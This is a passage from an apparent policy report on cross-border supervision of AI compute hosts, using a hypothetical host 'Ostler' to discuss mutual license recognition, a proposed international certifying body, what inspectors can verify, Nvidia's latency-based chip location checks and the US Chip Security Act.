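Flight International reported that even in aviation, states occasionally refused to recognize ICAO's mandate to audit them, citing sovereignty. Governments would probably resist more if foreign auditors wanted to inspect data centers that also serve their armed forces.

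### Mutual recognition of host licenses

The simplest design needs only two states. A and C could recognize each other's host licenses in roughly these steps:

1. They compare their rules and agree on minimum requirements, for example on customer checks, protection of weights, records and shutting off clients.
2. Each satisfies itself that the other's inspectors or approved auditors are competent.
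3. A inspects Ostler and issues a license.
4. C accepts that license in place of its own, so Ostler can serve clients in C without a second inspection.
5. A tells C at once if it suspends the license or learns of a serious incident. C can ask A to investigate, and can withdraw recognition if A does nothing.

For the second step, states could use two existing networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Their members check that certifiers and laboratories are competent, and each member accepts the others' accreditations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* says that these networks provide the infrastructure for mutual recognition but must extend their work to AI.

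*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, measures some of the preconditions. It records whether a country's accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, whether the country has an agreement on AI regulation with another country, and whether its market access rules cover AI services from abroad. A country could meet all three and still have no one accredited to inspect an AI host.

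The licenses must also cover the same risks. If A's license only showed that Ostler could recover from a cooling failure, C would learn nothing from it about the model's safeguards. Secret rules would also make recognition harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defense and national security, partly because governments often do not publish their rules in these fields. A and C would probably have to limit recognition to civilian services, and even then C might not know which rules applied to Ostler's military clients on the same machines.

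### Certifying states

Agreements between pairs of states would multiply quickly. Twenty states would need 190 of them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a single International AI Organization (IAIO) modeled partly on ICAO. It would certify whole jurisdictions, while each state would continue to supervise its own companies. A summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, sets out how it could begin and grow:

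1. A few states, perhaps including some major powers, found the organization.
2. They agree on minimum standards and on a procedure for judging a state's rules.
3. The organization certifies states whose rules meet the standards and which enforce them.
4. As a condition of certification, members ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states.
5. Members may also have to ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to uncertified states.
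6. The trade restrictions give other states a reason to join.

This design gives state A a motive to supervise its hosts, which it otherwise lacks. If A let hosts operate unchecked, it could lose its certificate and therefore the supply of chips for its whole data center industry. Careful hosts would suffer too, which might be unfair but would give them a reason to press for better supervision.

The import ban would have to be adapted for Ostler. Trager and colleagues write about goods, and customs officers can stop a robot at the border but not an answer that arrives over the internet. C would have to forbid its companies to buy AI services from uncertified states and require them to say where their requests are processed. A cloud company with data centers in several countries might be unable to tell them reliably where that happens.

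The proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Its effectiveness would depend on which states joined. If the main chip-producing states stayed out, the organization would have little to withhold from uncertified states. If the United States and China led rival groups, a state that one group refused to certify could buy chips from the other. The IAIO has not been created, and its potential founders have shown limited willingness to trust one another's AI rules.

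More intrusive designs are possible. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range. In the least intrusive design, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force go further and monitor how well states regulate. In the most intrusive, international inspectors would visit large data centers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Such visits would help if C did not trust A's inspectors at all, but A would have to let foreign officials into its data centers.

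The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another possibility, in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The host supplying the computing power would verify this notification before giving the developer access. The scheme could develop into a licensing system in which only developers certified by states could access large amounts of computing power.

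This proposal concerns large training runs, as does *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which examines how governments could be sure that nobody trains a dangerous model in secret. The customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed also did not cover inference. Little in these schemes would therefore apply to a state that wanted to rely on another state's supervision of Ostler.

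### What an inspector could verify

A license is only as trustworthy as the inspection behind it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that inspectors can verify some facts about AI now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power, its division between training and inference, and whether a company follows its safety procedures. They cannot yet reliably verify what happens inside a model. At Ostler, an inspector could attempt the following:

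| Question | What the inspector could do | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does Ostler have? | Count them and compare serial numbers with import records | Whether it rents more chips elsewhere |
| Which model does it run? | Compare the stored weights with the developer's files | Whether the same weights answer clients after the visit |
| Do the safeguards work? | Send test requests | Whether other requests get around them, or some clients receive an unprotected version |
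| Who are the clients? | Read contracts, payment records and ownership documents | Who uses the service through a reseller |
| Can Ostler cut off a client? | Order a drill | Little, as long as the same staff and equipment remain |

An inspector can answer mundane questions better than harder ones. Surprise visits would help with the harder ones, although Ostler could still switch back to the approved model as the inspector arrived. Moving 4,000 chips would take longer and require trucks. Employees are also useful because they know what happens between visits, and the UN brief lists whistleblower protection among its four main ways of verifying AI.

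Software could help between visits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software sends data from the servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptography to confirm that the parts are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. Ostler's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, which the software supports without this check.

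Fleet Intelligence judges a chip's location partly by how long its messages take, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. The principle is simple. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, the signal has made the trip twice, so the chip is at most

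distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometers

away. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal faster. The method would not, however, distinguish a chip in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia. It also works only if the chip itself replies, so the secret key that identifies the chip must be hard to copy.

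TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location does not show who uses its computing power, which was the open question about Speedmatrix's chips in Johor.

More ambitious hardware might reveal something about what the chips are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes sealed meters that could be added to existing machines to report energy use and the traffic between chips, but these could not show what the chips were computing. Some current chips also support confidential computing, which would let Ostler and an inspector run an agreed test without Ostler revealing the model or the inspector revealing the questions. The Board doubts that this is secure against every state. Future chips might be able to prove any property of a computation, but experts disagree about whether and when. Optimists expect this capability to be in production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens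 of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

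*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defense package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible mechanisms. The department would choose the mechanism, so the act would not necessarily lead to electronic tracking. The version the committee approved in March would give the department up to a year and require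 it to use techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so an operator could hide evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and it applies even more to a host that only has to hide a file. The Commerce Department could address the problem by ordering inspections at short notice.

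In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia's announcement in November also makes the association's claim harder to believe. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for hosts that fail to comply.

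Supporters also see a benefit for host states. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that without location checks the United States must either restrict exports broadly or accept a lot of smuggling. With the checks, it could approve more sales, and a country like Malaysia might get chips more easily.

State A would not automatically receive Ostler's location data, though. The data would go to Nvidia, which intends it for audits by the US government. A could require Ostler to provide the same data as a condition of registration or a license, but it would still have to ask Ostler which model the chips were running and for whom.
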